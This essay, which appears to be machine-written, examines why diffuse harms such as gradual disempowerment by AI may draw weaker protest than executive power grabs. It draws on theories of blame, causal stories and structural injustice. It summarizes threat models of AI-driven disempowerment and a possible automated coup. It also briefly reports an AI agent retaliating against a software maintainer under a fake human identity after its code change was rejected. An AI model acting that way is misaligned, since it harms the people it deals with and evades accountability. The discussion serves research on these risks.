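# Blame and Mobilization Against Diffuse Harms Without a Visible Opponent

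## The argument from the missing opponent

People mobilize when they act together on a shared grievance, by marching, striking, suing or organizing a vote. Hardship alone does not explain when this happens, since people often put up with serious hardship for years. Blame may be part of the explanation, because people may act more readily when they can say who wronged them or who ought to put things right. It can be difficult to assign blame for harms such as dirty air, rising rents or the decline of a trade, which can result from thousands of separate decisions, most of them ordinary and legal. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to cause a similarly diffuse harm, in which people lose influence over their economies and governments little by little without anyone setting out to take it from them. If blame matters to protest, such a loss might meet less resistance than a politician's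 seizure of power.

### A packed court and an automated country

In early December 2004 the president of Ecuador, Lucio Gutiérrez, called a special session of Congress. According to Transparency International's *Ecuador faces institutional crisis*, 52 members of the 100-seat chamber voted to replace 27 of the 31 Supreme Court justices with their own political allies. The *Chronology of the fall of Lucio Gutiérrez*, compiled from Ecuadorian newspapers, shows that a decisive protest was slow to form. The main indigenous organization, CONAIE, stayed away from a February march because it saw the crisis as a quarrel within the oligarchy, and a national strike on 13 April drew a weak response. That evening, callers to a Quito radio station proposed a demonstration, and crowds came out banging pans and demanding the president's resignation. Gutiérrez called them outlaws, and they adopted the word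 as their name.

Gutiérrez announced the court's dissolution on 15 April, and Congress voted to dissolve it two days later, but the protests kept growing. Undoing his measure no longer satisfied the crowds, who by then wanted him gone. More than 100,000 people marched to the presidential palace on 19 April, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Ecuadorians oust President Gutiérrez (Rebellion of the Forajidos), 2005*, and Congress removed him from office the next day.

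The contrasting case is hypothetical, since no country has yet gone through it. A hospital stops letting human surgeons operate because the machine makes fewer mistakes and keeping a person in charge would look reckless. A tax office automates its casework to clear a backlog. Households let AI manage their accounts, then tutor their children, then work out which candidate they should vote for. Each decision has a sensible reason. After twenty years, wages make up a small share of national income and the treasury depends largely on taxes from AI companies. Elections still take place, but ministers have little need to worry about what workers or voters think. A citizen who dislikes the result could list the decisions that led to it, including several of her own, but could not name a day on which it happened.

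### Executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment

Political scientists call much of what elected leaders like Gutiérrez do "executive aggrandizement." Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, used the term for the process in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one. It is slower than a coup and does not replace the executive. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that the change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

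Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan passed two dozen constitutional changes by referendum, including one that let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. In Venezuela, the government packed the Supreme Court entirely through legislation. Human Rights Watch (2004) reported that President Hugo Chávez signed a law enlarging the court from 20 to 32 members, and that his coalition in Congress then filled the new seats by simple majority. Each of these measures can be traced to identifiable people, however lawful it looks.

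The imagined country comes from a different literature. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because a state that depends on taxes from its citizens' labor has a reason to give them a say. As AI replaces human work and judgment, both kinds of influence weaken. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies that gain from automation can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion to allow more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be permanent, and possibly as bad as extinction.

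Unlike older accounts of AI catastrophe, their hypothesis works "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines or people. Competition drives the process, because a firm or ministry that insists on keeping humans in important roles falls behind those that do not, and they eventually displace it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on such questions, that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully served whoever operated it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this type and the mechanisms they rely on.

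Duvenaud added a qualification. He thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss followed by a faster one, such as a coup, once much of the military is automated and citizens have less influence over the state. In that case an identifiable usurper would appear, but only after people had lost much of their power to stop one.

### Diffuse harms and opponents

A diffuse harm comes from many small contributions, none of which would cause it alone, and it usually falls on many victims. The losses in the automated country fit this definition, and the contributors there are largely the same people as the victims. This overlap may start early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous machines. In that case, workers would lose work to other workers with better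 tools.

A diffuse harm is different from a harm whose cause is merely hard to trace. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a language model licensed from a second company. An update to the model makes the tool biased, and the company using the tool neither knows about the change nor can reverse it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains like this as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly pass the blame along. Yet a single update may have caused all the harm, and an investigator with access to the records could find it. In the automated country, complete records would show only a very long list of small causes.

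An opponent, or antagonist, is an identifiable agent whom aggrieved people hold responsible and whom a campaign can act against. The Global Nonviolent Action Database has a field for the opponent in its case records, and the entry for Ecuador is "President Gutiérrez". An agent can meet one of the two conditions in this definition and fail the other. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an AI agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer after its proposed code change was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it. An angry maintainer could blame the program, the only identifiable actor, but could not sue it or have it imprisoned.

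The definition depends on whom people hold responsible for the harm, even if they are wrong. A harm with no true culprit can therefore still have an opponent if enough people blame the same target.

### How a named harm can stall

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper on legal disputes, divides the path from an injury to a demand into naming, blaming and claiming.

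Naming happens when a person recognizes that an experience has injured her. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking it for granted. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance. The sick worker holds his employer, or the manufacturer of the insulation, at fault. He must also believe that something could be done about it, however unlikely. Claiming means taking the grievance to the party at fault and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, or delays long enough, the claim becomes a dispute.

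Only a small fraction of injuries get to the end of this path, and Felstiner and colleagues noted that most drop out early. Their example of a harm that stalls at the second stage is inflation. A shopper whose food bill has gone up by a fifth can easily name the injury and say exactly how large it is. But a complaint about prices in general, like one about the weather, is "against no one in particular", so by their definition it is not a grievance.

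A translator whose fees have halved since her clients began using AI could be in the same position. She knows what she has lost and roughly when, but it is unclear whom she should blame. Her clients were trying to save money, as were their competitors. The companies that built the models never dealt with her. Other translators accepted lower rates to edit machine output, and perhaps she did too. If so, she may blame herself. Felstiner and colleagues drew on psychological research to argue that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain about it if they do. People complain more readily when they can blame someone else, especially someone who seems to have done the harm on purpose.

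Blame can also shift. Felstiner and colleagues told of a woman who described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. A public example had turned their shame into outrage. The response to a harm that has stalled at the blaming stage may therefore resume if someone gives a persuasive account of who is at fault. However, the framework was designed for studying disputes, mostly between individuals and the firms, landlords or officials they deal with, and it does not test whether blame leads people to protest.

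### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument about where resistance to AI's effects will come from, and how much of it there will be.

1. People are more likely to mobilize against a harm when they blame specific agents for it.
2. Democratic backsliding, in which those who control the state weaken its democratic institutions, usually supplies someone to blame.
3. Gradual disempowerment by AI does not.
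4. So, other things equal, resistance to gradual disempowerment will be weaker than resistance to backsliding.

Step 1 is a causal claim, so a correlation would support it only weakly. Activists may well name culprits more often than other people do, but they could have learned whom to blame after joining. Experiments would provide better evidence if they described the same hardship to all participants, named a culprit to only some, and measured what people did as well as what they said they would do. Large movements against harms that nobody in particular had caused would count against the step, particularly if they grew without first finding someone to accuse.

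For step 2 to hold, a decree must carry a leader's name and citizens must see it as an injury. Bermeo's article gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it. She thought court-packing and media restrictions were probably easier to present as dangers to democracy than changes to district boundaries or voter registration, which may seem too technical to draw a crowd. But she also warned that leaders can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests, and that gradual backsliding often lacks a "bright spark" to set off action. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases and concluded that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. If that pattern is general, people have trouble naming the injury even where blaming someone for it would be easy. Step 2 needs evidence that citizens identified both the damage and who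 caused it while there was still time to act, in many countries and not just in those where the president fell, as in Ecuador.

Step 3 can mean either that no agent in fact bears much of the responsibility for disempowerment, or that people will not hold anyone responsible. Testing the first claim means examining who makes the decisions, and whether any company or government could change the course of events by acting differently. The argument needs the second claim, which can be tested with opinion surveys and the record of campaigns. Surveys would support it if they found that people who fear for their jobs mostly blame "technology", or divide the blame among dozens of parties. The claim would be weaker if these people mostly named the same few companies or officials, and if campaigners had found ways to press those targets through courts, legislatures or boycotts.

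Nguyen and colleagues offer some support for a stronger form of the step. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions under which no amount of effort can make anyone answerable for what an AI system does, and they detected 17 of them in OpenClaw. But they chose that system to illustrate the framework, so the count is weak evidence of how common the conditions are elsewhere. Being answerable is also a formal matter that requires a body able to demand an explanation and impose consequences, so the public can still blame a company that no court or regulator can reach.

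The conclusion in step 4 is comparative and depends heavily on the phrase "other things equal". Backsliding leaders command the police. In Ecuador the repression left two people dead and 417 wounded, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Such leaders also tend to act where a majority already supports them, as Bermeo pointed out. A harm without an opponent may have no one to repress protests against it, which could make protesting easier. Comparing turnout at pro-democracy marches and at protests against AI would therefore be a poor test of the argument, because the two causes differ in urgency, familiarity and risk as well as in blame. It would be more useful to compare harms of similar size and speed where one has a recognized culprit and the other has none.

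Weak resistance to disempowerment would not prove the argument right either. Duvenaud expects that people could all see the danger, have good advice about it, and still fail to coordinate, as governments have failed to prevent wars they saw coming. This coordination problem would remain even if everyone agreed on whom to blame.

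## Kinds of causal story and kinds of responsibility

A translator whose fees have halved might blame greedy clients for dropping her or, given the same facts, describe the loss as a normal result of new technology. Each explanation is a causal story, a public account of how a harm came about that implies who, if anyone, is to blame.

### Stone's four causes

The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted such stories by two questions in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). The first is whether somebody guided the action that led to the harm, meaning that they chose and controlled it. The second is whether anybody intended the consequences. Together, the answers give four kinds of cause.

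| | Someone intended the consequences | Nobody intended the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional: a company sells cigarettes after receiving evidence that they are harmful | Inadvertent: a law meant to raise reading and math scores squeezes out art and music |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: a clerk applies a benefit rule to the letter, as its drafters wanted, and a family loses its income | Accidental: a hurricane floods a town |

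An accidental story attributes the harm to nature, luck or an out-of-control machine, and so leaves nobody to blame. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* uses the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 as an example of an inadvertent story, in which a well-meant policy goes wrong. Harm from carelessness or neglect also counts as inadvertent.

The cigarette example, also from the chapter, stretches the word "intended", since the companies wanted to sell cigarettes, not to cause cancer. Campaigners often do the same. A harm that a company foresaw and accepted looks much more like a crime than a side effect does.

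Mechanical causes are the least familiar. Somebody designs, programs or trains an intermediary to bring about a result, and the intermediary then acts without will or discretion. The intermediary may be a machine or an official who follows a rule strictly. The chapter classifies a false alert in 2018 as mechanical. The state of Hawaii warned residents of an incoming missile, and officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The alert fits this category badly by Stone's two questions, because nobody intended a panic and a malfunction counts as an accident. The difference matters in practice because an official who says "the system did it" could mean that the system failed or that it did what its designers wanted, and only the second meaning traces the result directly to a person.

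### How advocates move a problem from one cell to another

Stone was more interested in the fights over how to classify harms than in classifying them herself. People who want something done about a problem try to show that what looked like an accident was under human control, and preferably that someone intended it or knew about it. The people they accuse try to pass the harm off as bad luck or, if they can't, claim that they didn't foresee it.

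Car safety is a well-known case. For years most Americans blamed road deaths on bad luck or bad driving. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers were building cars whose design caused some crashes and worsened injuries in others, and that they had neglected safety features they could have fitted. He changed the causal story from one of accident or driver carelessness to one that held manufacturers such as General Motors responsible.

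News reports also attribute factory closings to different causes, including foreign competition and trade policy, costly government policies, changing markets, and outside shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. In Stone's terms, the pandemic is an accident, while a costly regulation is an inadvertent cause created by a government. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) built a survey experiment around General Motors closings in the United States and Canada. They argue that such frames change whom the public holds responsible, and with that the incentives of politicians and the policies people prefer. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Establishing Causality*, describes causal stories as tools for persuading policymakers to adopt a specific solution. Stone similarly argued that a widely believed story can give an agency or profession the authority to act as the "fixer".

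Stone set apart a group of complex causes, in which harm comes from a technical system too intricate for anyone to control, from the ingrained habits of large organizations, or from social patterns that reproduce themselves over generations. She thought such explanations, however accurate, were not much use in politics because they identify no single place where control lies, nobody who can plausibly be held responsible, and no obvious place to intervene. In political argument they work much like accidents, because they imply that everyone involved is innocent.

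Gradual disempowerment, as proponents of the idea describe it, is a complex cause in this sense. But Stone's observation is about which stories persuade people. People may still tell a simple story about a complex harm, and that story may prevail even if it is false.

### Causing a harm, deserving blame, paying and repairing

"Responsible" can describe at least four relations between an agent and a harm, which ordinary speech does not distinguish. Suppose a careful driver hits a child who has run into the road. The driver caused the injury but is not blameworthy, because she took every precaution. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, uses a similar example, taken from the philosopher David Miller, to show that someone can produce an outcome without being at fault. The driver or her insurer may still be liable, meaning legally required to pay, if the country has a rule of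 strict liability for motorists. The duty to prevent another collision may fall on the city, which had no part in this one but can build a crossing.

There are other cases in which someone bears one of the four kinds of responsibility without another. A landlord who evicts a family out of spite may be blameworthy but owe nothing, if the lease allowed the eviction. A fire brigade has a duty to put out fires that it did not start.

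In *The Culture of Public Problems*, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield (1981) distinguished causal responsibility, which is a matter of belief about what produced a problem, from political responsibility, which is a matter of policy about which person or office must do something about it. He developed the distinction while studying drunk driving in the United States. A crash involves a driver, a drink, a car, a road and a place to drink that people can often reach only by car, so reformers could have started with any of them. As the review *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* recounts, Gusfield thought that research and policy had settled on a "drama of individualism" centered on the "killer drunk" and neglected institutions and physical surroundings. He saw this focus as the result of political and ethical choices, not as something objective conditions made necessary.

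The political scientist Shanto Iyengar made almost the same distinction in *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989). He separated causal responsibility (the origin of a problem) from treatment responsibility (who can relieve it). Residents of Suffolk County, New York, answered questions about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. On all four issues, their views about responsibility helped predict their opinions, independently of party, ideology, political information and social status. People tended to think badly of whoever they believed had caused a problem and well of whoever they believed could treat it, and the same government can be seen in either role.

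### Iyengar's experiments with television news

Iyengar suspected that the form of evening news reports shapes how viewers attribute responsibility. An episodic report follows a particular case or event, such as one family that cannot pay its heating bill. A thematic report gives background, such as the national poverty rate or cuts to a federal program. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic stories to a telephoto lens and thematic stories to a wide-angle lens. Iyengar found that most coverage of public issues was episodic.

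In the experiments for *Is Anyone Responsible?*, he showed participants a videotape of several news stories. One story differed between groups, with some people seeing an episodic report on an issue and others a thematic one. Participants then explained in their own words what caused the problem and what could be done about it. The studies covered crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran.

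The contrast was clearest for poverty. People who had seen thematic reports held society responsible, naming failed government programs, the political climate or economic conditions, according to a summary by Springer and Harwood (2023). Those who had watched reports about particular poor people were more likely to hold the poor themselves responsible. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued from results of this kind that television's reliance on episodic reports led viewers to attribute national problems to private individuals, and so hid the connection between those problems and what political leaders had done or failed to do.

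The poverty result complicates the view that a movement needs a face to blame. Viewers who saw a poor person's face did assign blame more personally, but they blamed that person. The thematic reports also had a mixed effect. Voters can remove the officials behind a failed government program, but nobody in particular is behind "economic conditions," so thematic coverage may take blame away from poor people without placing it on anyone else.

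It is unclear how far these findings extend. Iyengar's participants answered soon after a single viewing, and network television no longer dominates the news as it did in the 1980s. Simmons (2019) looked for a similar effect in opinion about police shootings. The episodic version highlighted the officer's excellent credentials, and the thematic version highlighted racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected the thematic version to produce more blame and harsher recommended punishments for the officer and his superiors. The evidence for an effect was inconclusive, but blame differed significantly with respondents' race and ideology. One news report may do little to change opinions on an issue where people have already chosen sides.

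### Many hands

Experiments like these show whom people blame but not whether anyone deserves it, which is hard to judge when a great many people contributed to the harm.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands", which is now its usual name. He rejected the two standard solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organization as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means.

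Hannah Arendt described a weakness of the collective answer in the phrase "Where all are guilty, nobody is". *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020) explains that she was attacking the idea that all Germans shared the guilt for Nazi crimes. She thought this idea gave excellent cover to the people who had committed the crimes.

Thompson preferred to keep asking about individuals. He asked whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he responded to an excuse officials often use, that someone else would have done it if they had not. This is often true, since people in organizations are replaceable. But if it clears the first official, it also clears her replacement and everyone after that, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore adjusted the causal test so that an act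 counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

He also recommended describing the harm more narrowly. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, it may be possible to say who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well, even if no one can say who caused all the environmental damage. The philosophers Braham and van Hees similarly distinguish a "responsibility void", in which no individual is responsible for the outcome at all, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Many apparent voids may turn out to be cases of fragmented responsibility.

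Even so, Thompson conceded that after investigators have given every individual an appropriate share of blame, the disaster can still be larger than those shares combined. He proposed that governments assign responsibility in advance, by giving named people with enough independence and knowledge the job of finding and correcting flaws in how an organization works. If those people neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contributed to it. He acknowledged the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

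### One driver on a Sunday afternoon

Unlike officials, who have job descriptions, superiors and files, the billions of people who cause climate change belong to no common organization. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argued that an individual emitter may do nothing wrong. His example was driving a gas-guzzling car on a sunny afternoon purely for fun. He examined a series of moral principles and found no defensible one that would oblige individuals to reduce their emissions.

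Responsibility depends heavily on causation. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, considers a flood that injures somebody thirty-five years in the future. On one common view, a driver caused the injury only if her emissions were both necessary and sufficient for it. They were not necessary, because the flood would have happened anyway, and they were hardly sufficient, because one car's exhaust would not cause a flood by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to burst its banks downstream.

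In *It's Not My Fault* he still allowed that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that publicly condemning wasteful driving might be justified. In the terms used above, he denied the blame but kept the duty to repair, which he thought lay mainly with governments. He also thought citizens should press governments to meet it.

The causal step is the weakest part. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describe two women who each light a fire big enough to burn down a man's house. The fires join and the house burns. Neither fire was necessary, yet courts would hold both women liable, and few people would object. Lawyers have a test that handles such cases. An act passes if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm, and many small contributions meet this test.

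A defender of the Sunday driver can instead argue that nobody is required to make a sacrifice they know to be futile. Budolfson, who disagrees with Sinnott-Armstrong on other points, defends this familiar idea. The argument concerns what the driver could achieve by staying at home rather than what she caused by driving. It leaves open whether she should do something less futile, such as joining with others.

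### Sandy's apartment

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young built a theory on that opening. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) begins with Sandy, a single mother of two. A developer has bought her building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. She looks for somewhere closer, but the few apartments near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After searching for two months, she settles on a one-bedroom apartment a forty-five-minute drive from work. She has already spent her savings on the down payment for a car when she learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She cannot pay it and may end up homeless.

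Nobody in the story has broken a rule. The rental agent went out of his way to help. Sandy's old landlord could have kept the building, but neither law nor custom required him to. Young's list of contributors includes lenders, developers, transport planners, and ordinary renters and home buyers, such as young professionals who want to live downtown. It also includes Sandy, who follows others in preferring the suburbs and so adds slightly to the demand that prices her out of them.

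Young called Sandy's situation a structural injustice rather than bad luck because it is the predictable result of normal markets and institutions. She thought people miss such injustices because they rely on a "liability model" of responsibility, in which they look for an agent whose voluntary, informed act caused the harm. When they find no such agent, they tend to conclude that the harm is a misfortune. Stone made the same point about politicians when she remarked that complex causes pass for accidents.

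Her alternative was political responsibility, which she later called the "social connection model". Everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, without being guilty of anything. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together, though they have wide discretion about how. Risse (2011), reviewing Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, quotes her suggestion for Sandy's case, which was to persuade others that the threat of homelessness is an injustice and then work with them to change the practices behind it. People with more power, or more to gain from the existing arrangement, have more to do. Victims share the responsibility too, partly because they understand the problem best.

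Young wrote that banks deserve blame for refusing loans to whole neighborhoods, as do landlords for letting their buildings decay. But she thought that blaming people for a generally tight housing market would make them defensive and divide those who needed to cooperate. This is a prediction about behavior, so research on protest can test it better than philosophy can.

### Nussbaum's objection

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought that responsibility could not stay separate from guilt as time passed. Suppose a citizen has a responsibility to help change an unjust housing system this year, and does nothing. Under Young's model, she will still have a responsibility to act next year, but she will not be guilty of having failed to act this year. Nussbaum, as Guljar quotes her, held that "when the relevant time passes, she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility".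 Otherwise, she thought, people could ignore an injustice indefinitely without incurring any guilt.

Barry and Ferracioli add that if past failures never count, someone who can easily help today has little reason not to wait. Beck finds the tension in Young's own text, where she says that people "can and should be criticised" for taking too little action or none, but insists that this is not blame. He sees no good reason why such criticism could not be blame.

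Guljar defends Young by arguing that guilt and shame often make people withdraw, and that public pressure can hold the powerful to account without either. His own proposal includes barring executives from office if they knowingly maintained harmful practices. He justifies this by its effect on the system, not by what the executives deserve. But "knowingly" is one of the traditional tests of fault, which suggests that it is hard to choose targets without asking who was to blame.

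Nussbaum seems to have the stronger argument, but her objection leaves most of Young's theory intact. Home buyers are still not guilty merely because they bought homes. However, someone who contributed blamelessly can become blameworthy for standing by once she knows what is going on and could reasonably help to change it.

Barry and Ferracioli dispute the facts of Young's example. They argue that Sandy's plight can be traced to particular people, because political leaders decided how much to invest in social housing and whether to let investors leave properties empty. If those decisions were bad and the leaders could have made better ones, they are to blame in the ordinary sense, which Young's description of a market obscures.

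### A river with a hundred dischargers

A hypothetical river allows a cleaner test because we can change one fact at a time. A hundred small businesses, including laundries, workshops and dairies, each release one unit of waste into the river every day. Every business has a permit for exactly that amount. The fish are dying because the daily total exceeds sixty units, the most they can survive.

If one laundry stops, the total falls to ninety-nine units and the fish still die. By the simple test of necessity, the laundry did not cause the deaths. The same is true of every other business, so the test leads to the absurd result that none of them did. The lawyers' test does better because it counts a business as a cause if it is a necessary member of a group that would be enough to kill the fish. Any sixty-one businesses form such a group, and each is necessary to it because sixty units alone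 would do no damage. Every business belongs to many of these groups, so all hundred are causes.

The businesses are not yet blameworthy. If no one had measured the river, the laundry's owner could not have known that her permitted unit of discharge was part of a lethal total. A legislature could still hold the businesses liable without fault by charging each one a hundredth of the cost of restocking the river. No owner can fulfill the duty to repair alone, because forty businesses would have to stop discharging before the fish could live. The agency that issues the permits could make that possible by withdrawing forty of them or cutting every permit by two fifths.

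In this version nobody is to blame for the damage to the river so far, though there is a problem-solver. The lack of blame may not last, because once a biologist publishes the daily totals, the agency knows what its permits are doing. If it renews them unchanged, Nussbaum's argument applies and the agency becomes blameworthy for the next year's dead fish. An owner who lobbies against the cuts may be blameworthy too.

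Now suppose that one of the hundred, a tannery, releases fifty units through a hidden pipe at night, while the other ninety-nine together release another fifty. Without the tannery, the total would stay below sixty. The tannery is a fairly wicked culprit, but not a visible one. Residents see the same hundred modest businesses as before and may well conclude that everyone is a little at fault. They lack evidence, which an inspector with a meter could supply.

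Investigators may also choose not to look for individuals, or not to name them. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and read thousands of documents, then stated that it had not aimed to assign individual blame. Thompson reports that a former White House aide complained that the commission had adopted a "no fault" theory of government. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The public therefore could not conclude from the lack of individual blame that no official was at fault.

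In the last version, everybody knows about the tannery. But it may stand across a border, where its government will not act and no court or treaty body has authority over both banks. Or it may have closed thirty years ago and left a poison in the riverbed that nobody knows how to remove. In either case, the residents can name the culprit, but there is no problem-solver for them to usefully make demands of.

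"No culprit", "no visible culprit" and "no problem-solver" are therefore separate conditions, and each can occur without the others. People who say that a diffuse harm has "no one to blame" may mean any of the three. The conditions call for different responses. An investigation could reveal the tannery but could not find a guilty laundry, and neither the meter nor the verdict would create an authority with power over both banks.

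The conditions also differ in how they affect a campaign. A problem-solver that refuses to act can serve as an opponent just as well as a culprit can. Most countries, for example, have a central bank with a legal duty to keep prices stable. Even the shopper who complains about inflation can therefore blame the bank for letting her food bill keep rising, whether or not it caused the rise.

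## How blame leads people to protest

A shopper who blames the central bank for her food bill may only complain about it. Research on protest suggests four ways blame could lead her to protest. It can make people angry, help organizers present a hardship as a wrong, give a group someone to oppose, and help scattered people decide where to direct their efforts. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not automatically evidence for the others, since a person can get angry alone, while the choice of where to march matters only to a crowd.

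### Anger and the judgment that someone did wrong

According to appraisal theory, an approach in psychology, people's feelings about an event depend on how they interpret it as well as on how bad it is. Suppose a tree falls on a woman's parked car during a storm. If she thinks the storm caused it, she will probably be sad about the car and perhaps afraid of the next storm. Then a neighbor tells her that residents had reported the rotten trunk to the city three times. Her loss is the same, but she becomes angry because she now believes someone could have prevented it and had a duty to do so.

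Sad people often withdraw because what they have lost seems beyond recovery, and frightened people tend to look for safety. Angry people are more likely to want to confront whoever did wrong, which is much closer to what a protest requires. In Stone's terms, an accidental causal story tends to leave people sad or afraid, while a story with a culprit tends to make them angry.

Anger and blame tend to go together, but not always. People swear at printers and traffic jams without believing that anyone has wronged them. Anger can also come before blame, since people who are already angry are quicker to blame someone for the next mishap. Survey evidence that angry people blame the government therefore cannot establish that the blame caused the anger.

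### Frames that name an agent

People rarely work out the causes of a hardship by themselves. Politicians, journalists and organizers offer them interpretations, which sociologists call frames. An injustice frame presents a hardship as a wrong done by someone, which makes anger fitting. William Gamson argued in *Talking Politics* (1992) that such a frame needs a concrete target. People who attribute their suffering to impersonal forces, he wrote, are "taught to accept what cannot be changed", but those who attribute it to the malicious or selfish acts of an identifiable group will almost certainly feel indignant.

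David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: identifying a problem and who or what is to blame for it (diagnostic framing), proposing a remedy (prognostic framing), and urging people to take part (motivational framing). American opponents of slavery changed their diagnosis around 1830. Before then, moderate campaigners generally thought that Southern slaveholders had inherited an evil system and would gradually abolish it. The later movement called slavery a sin and attacked the popular belief that slaveholders were good Christians who mostly treated enslaved people well.

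Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, tested whether a concrete target makes a frame more persuasive. She studied 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and broke the organizers' leaflets into separate arguments, 186 of which assigned blame. Nearly 5,500 protesters explained in their own words why they had come, who or what was to blame and what should be done. After adjusting for other features of the leaflets and events, she estimated that 35 percent of protesters would repeat an accusation against a specific person, party or organization. The figure was 22 percent for general targets such as "banks" and 13 percent for abstract causes such as "the economic system".

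Everyone in this sample was already protesting, so the result does not show that naming a target makes people more likely to protest. Respondents filling in a questionnaire may also think of a politician's name faster than "privatization". Ketelaars compared two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts. One blamed the government and politics in general, while the other also named a party and a minister. But the second campaign also talked more about students' daily lives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of blame.

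In her data, an average of 40 percent of the accusations in leaflets at the four environmental demonstrations named a specific person or organization, nearly the same share as at protests against austerity. Organizers evidently had no great difficulty finding someone to accuse, even for a diffuse harm like climate change, which has very complicated causes.

### Us and them

In 2001, the social psychologists Bernd Simon and Bert Klandermans described how people come to see themselves as a group engaged in a political struggle. People first realize that they share a grievance, then blame an outside opponent for it, and then try to make the wider society take sides.

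Tenants in a cold apartment building could go through these steps. Each may at first assume that her own radiator is faulty. Once they talk and learn that they are all cold, they have a shared grievance, but they are still only neighbors with the same problem. When they conclude that the landlord has turned down the boiler to save money, they begin to see themselves as a group he is cheating. They then take the story to the newspaper and the city council, which must decide whether to support them. In Ecuador, the protesters even took their name from the president's insult.

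The process can break down if people blame members of their own group. If the tenants decide that the heating fails because the family on the top floor leaves its windows open, they will quarrel among themselves. Something similar could happen with any diffuse harm whose victims also contribute to it. Still, group identity can come from sources other than a shared opponent. Miners, teachers and members of ethnic minorities usually see themselves as a group long before a particular dispute begins, and can draw on that loyalty when it does.

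### A thousand protesters and five targets

Anger and loyalty do little to help people protest if they cannot agree on a target. Suppose nobody in a town has received wages for months, and 1,000 people are willing to march. Two hundred blame the mine's owner, 200 the regional governor, 200 the finance ministry, 200 the president and 200 the foreign lenders who demanded budget cuts. The authorities will ignore or break up any protest of fewer than 500 people, so if each group marches against its own target, all five protests will fail. People who foresee this will stay at home, and an outsider might mistake the lack of protest for apathy.

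An organizer now proposes that everyone march on the governor's office. She already has the 200 who blame him and needs 300 of the other 800, so the march can succeed even if 500 people refuse to join. She has not made anyone angrier or more willing to protest. She also doesn't have to prove that the governor caused the crisis, because people may join if they think he could find the money.

The split is sometimes less of a problem than in the example, because some kinds of protest put pressure on several targets at once. Blocking a railway hurts the mine, the region and the ministry, so the protesters do not have to agree on which of them is most at fault.

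### What the meta-analyses measured

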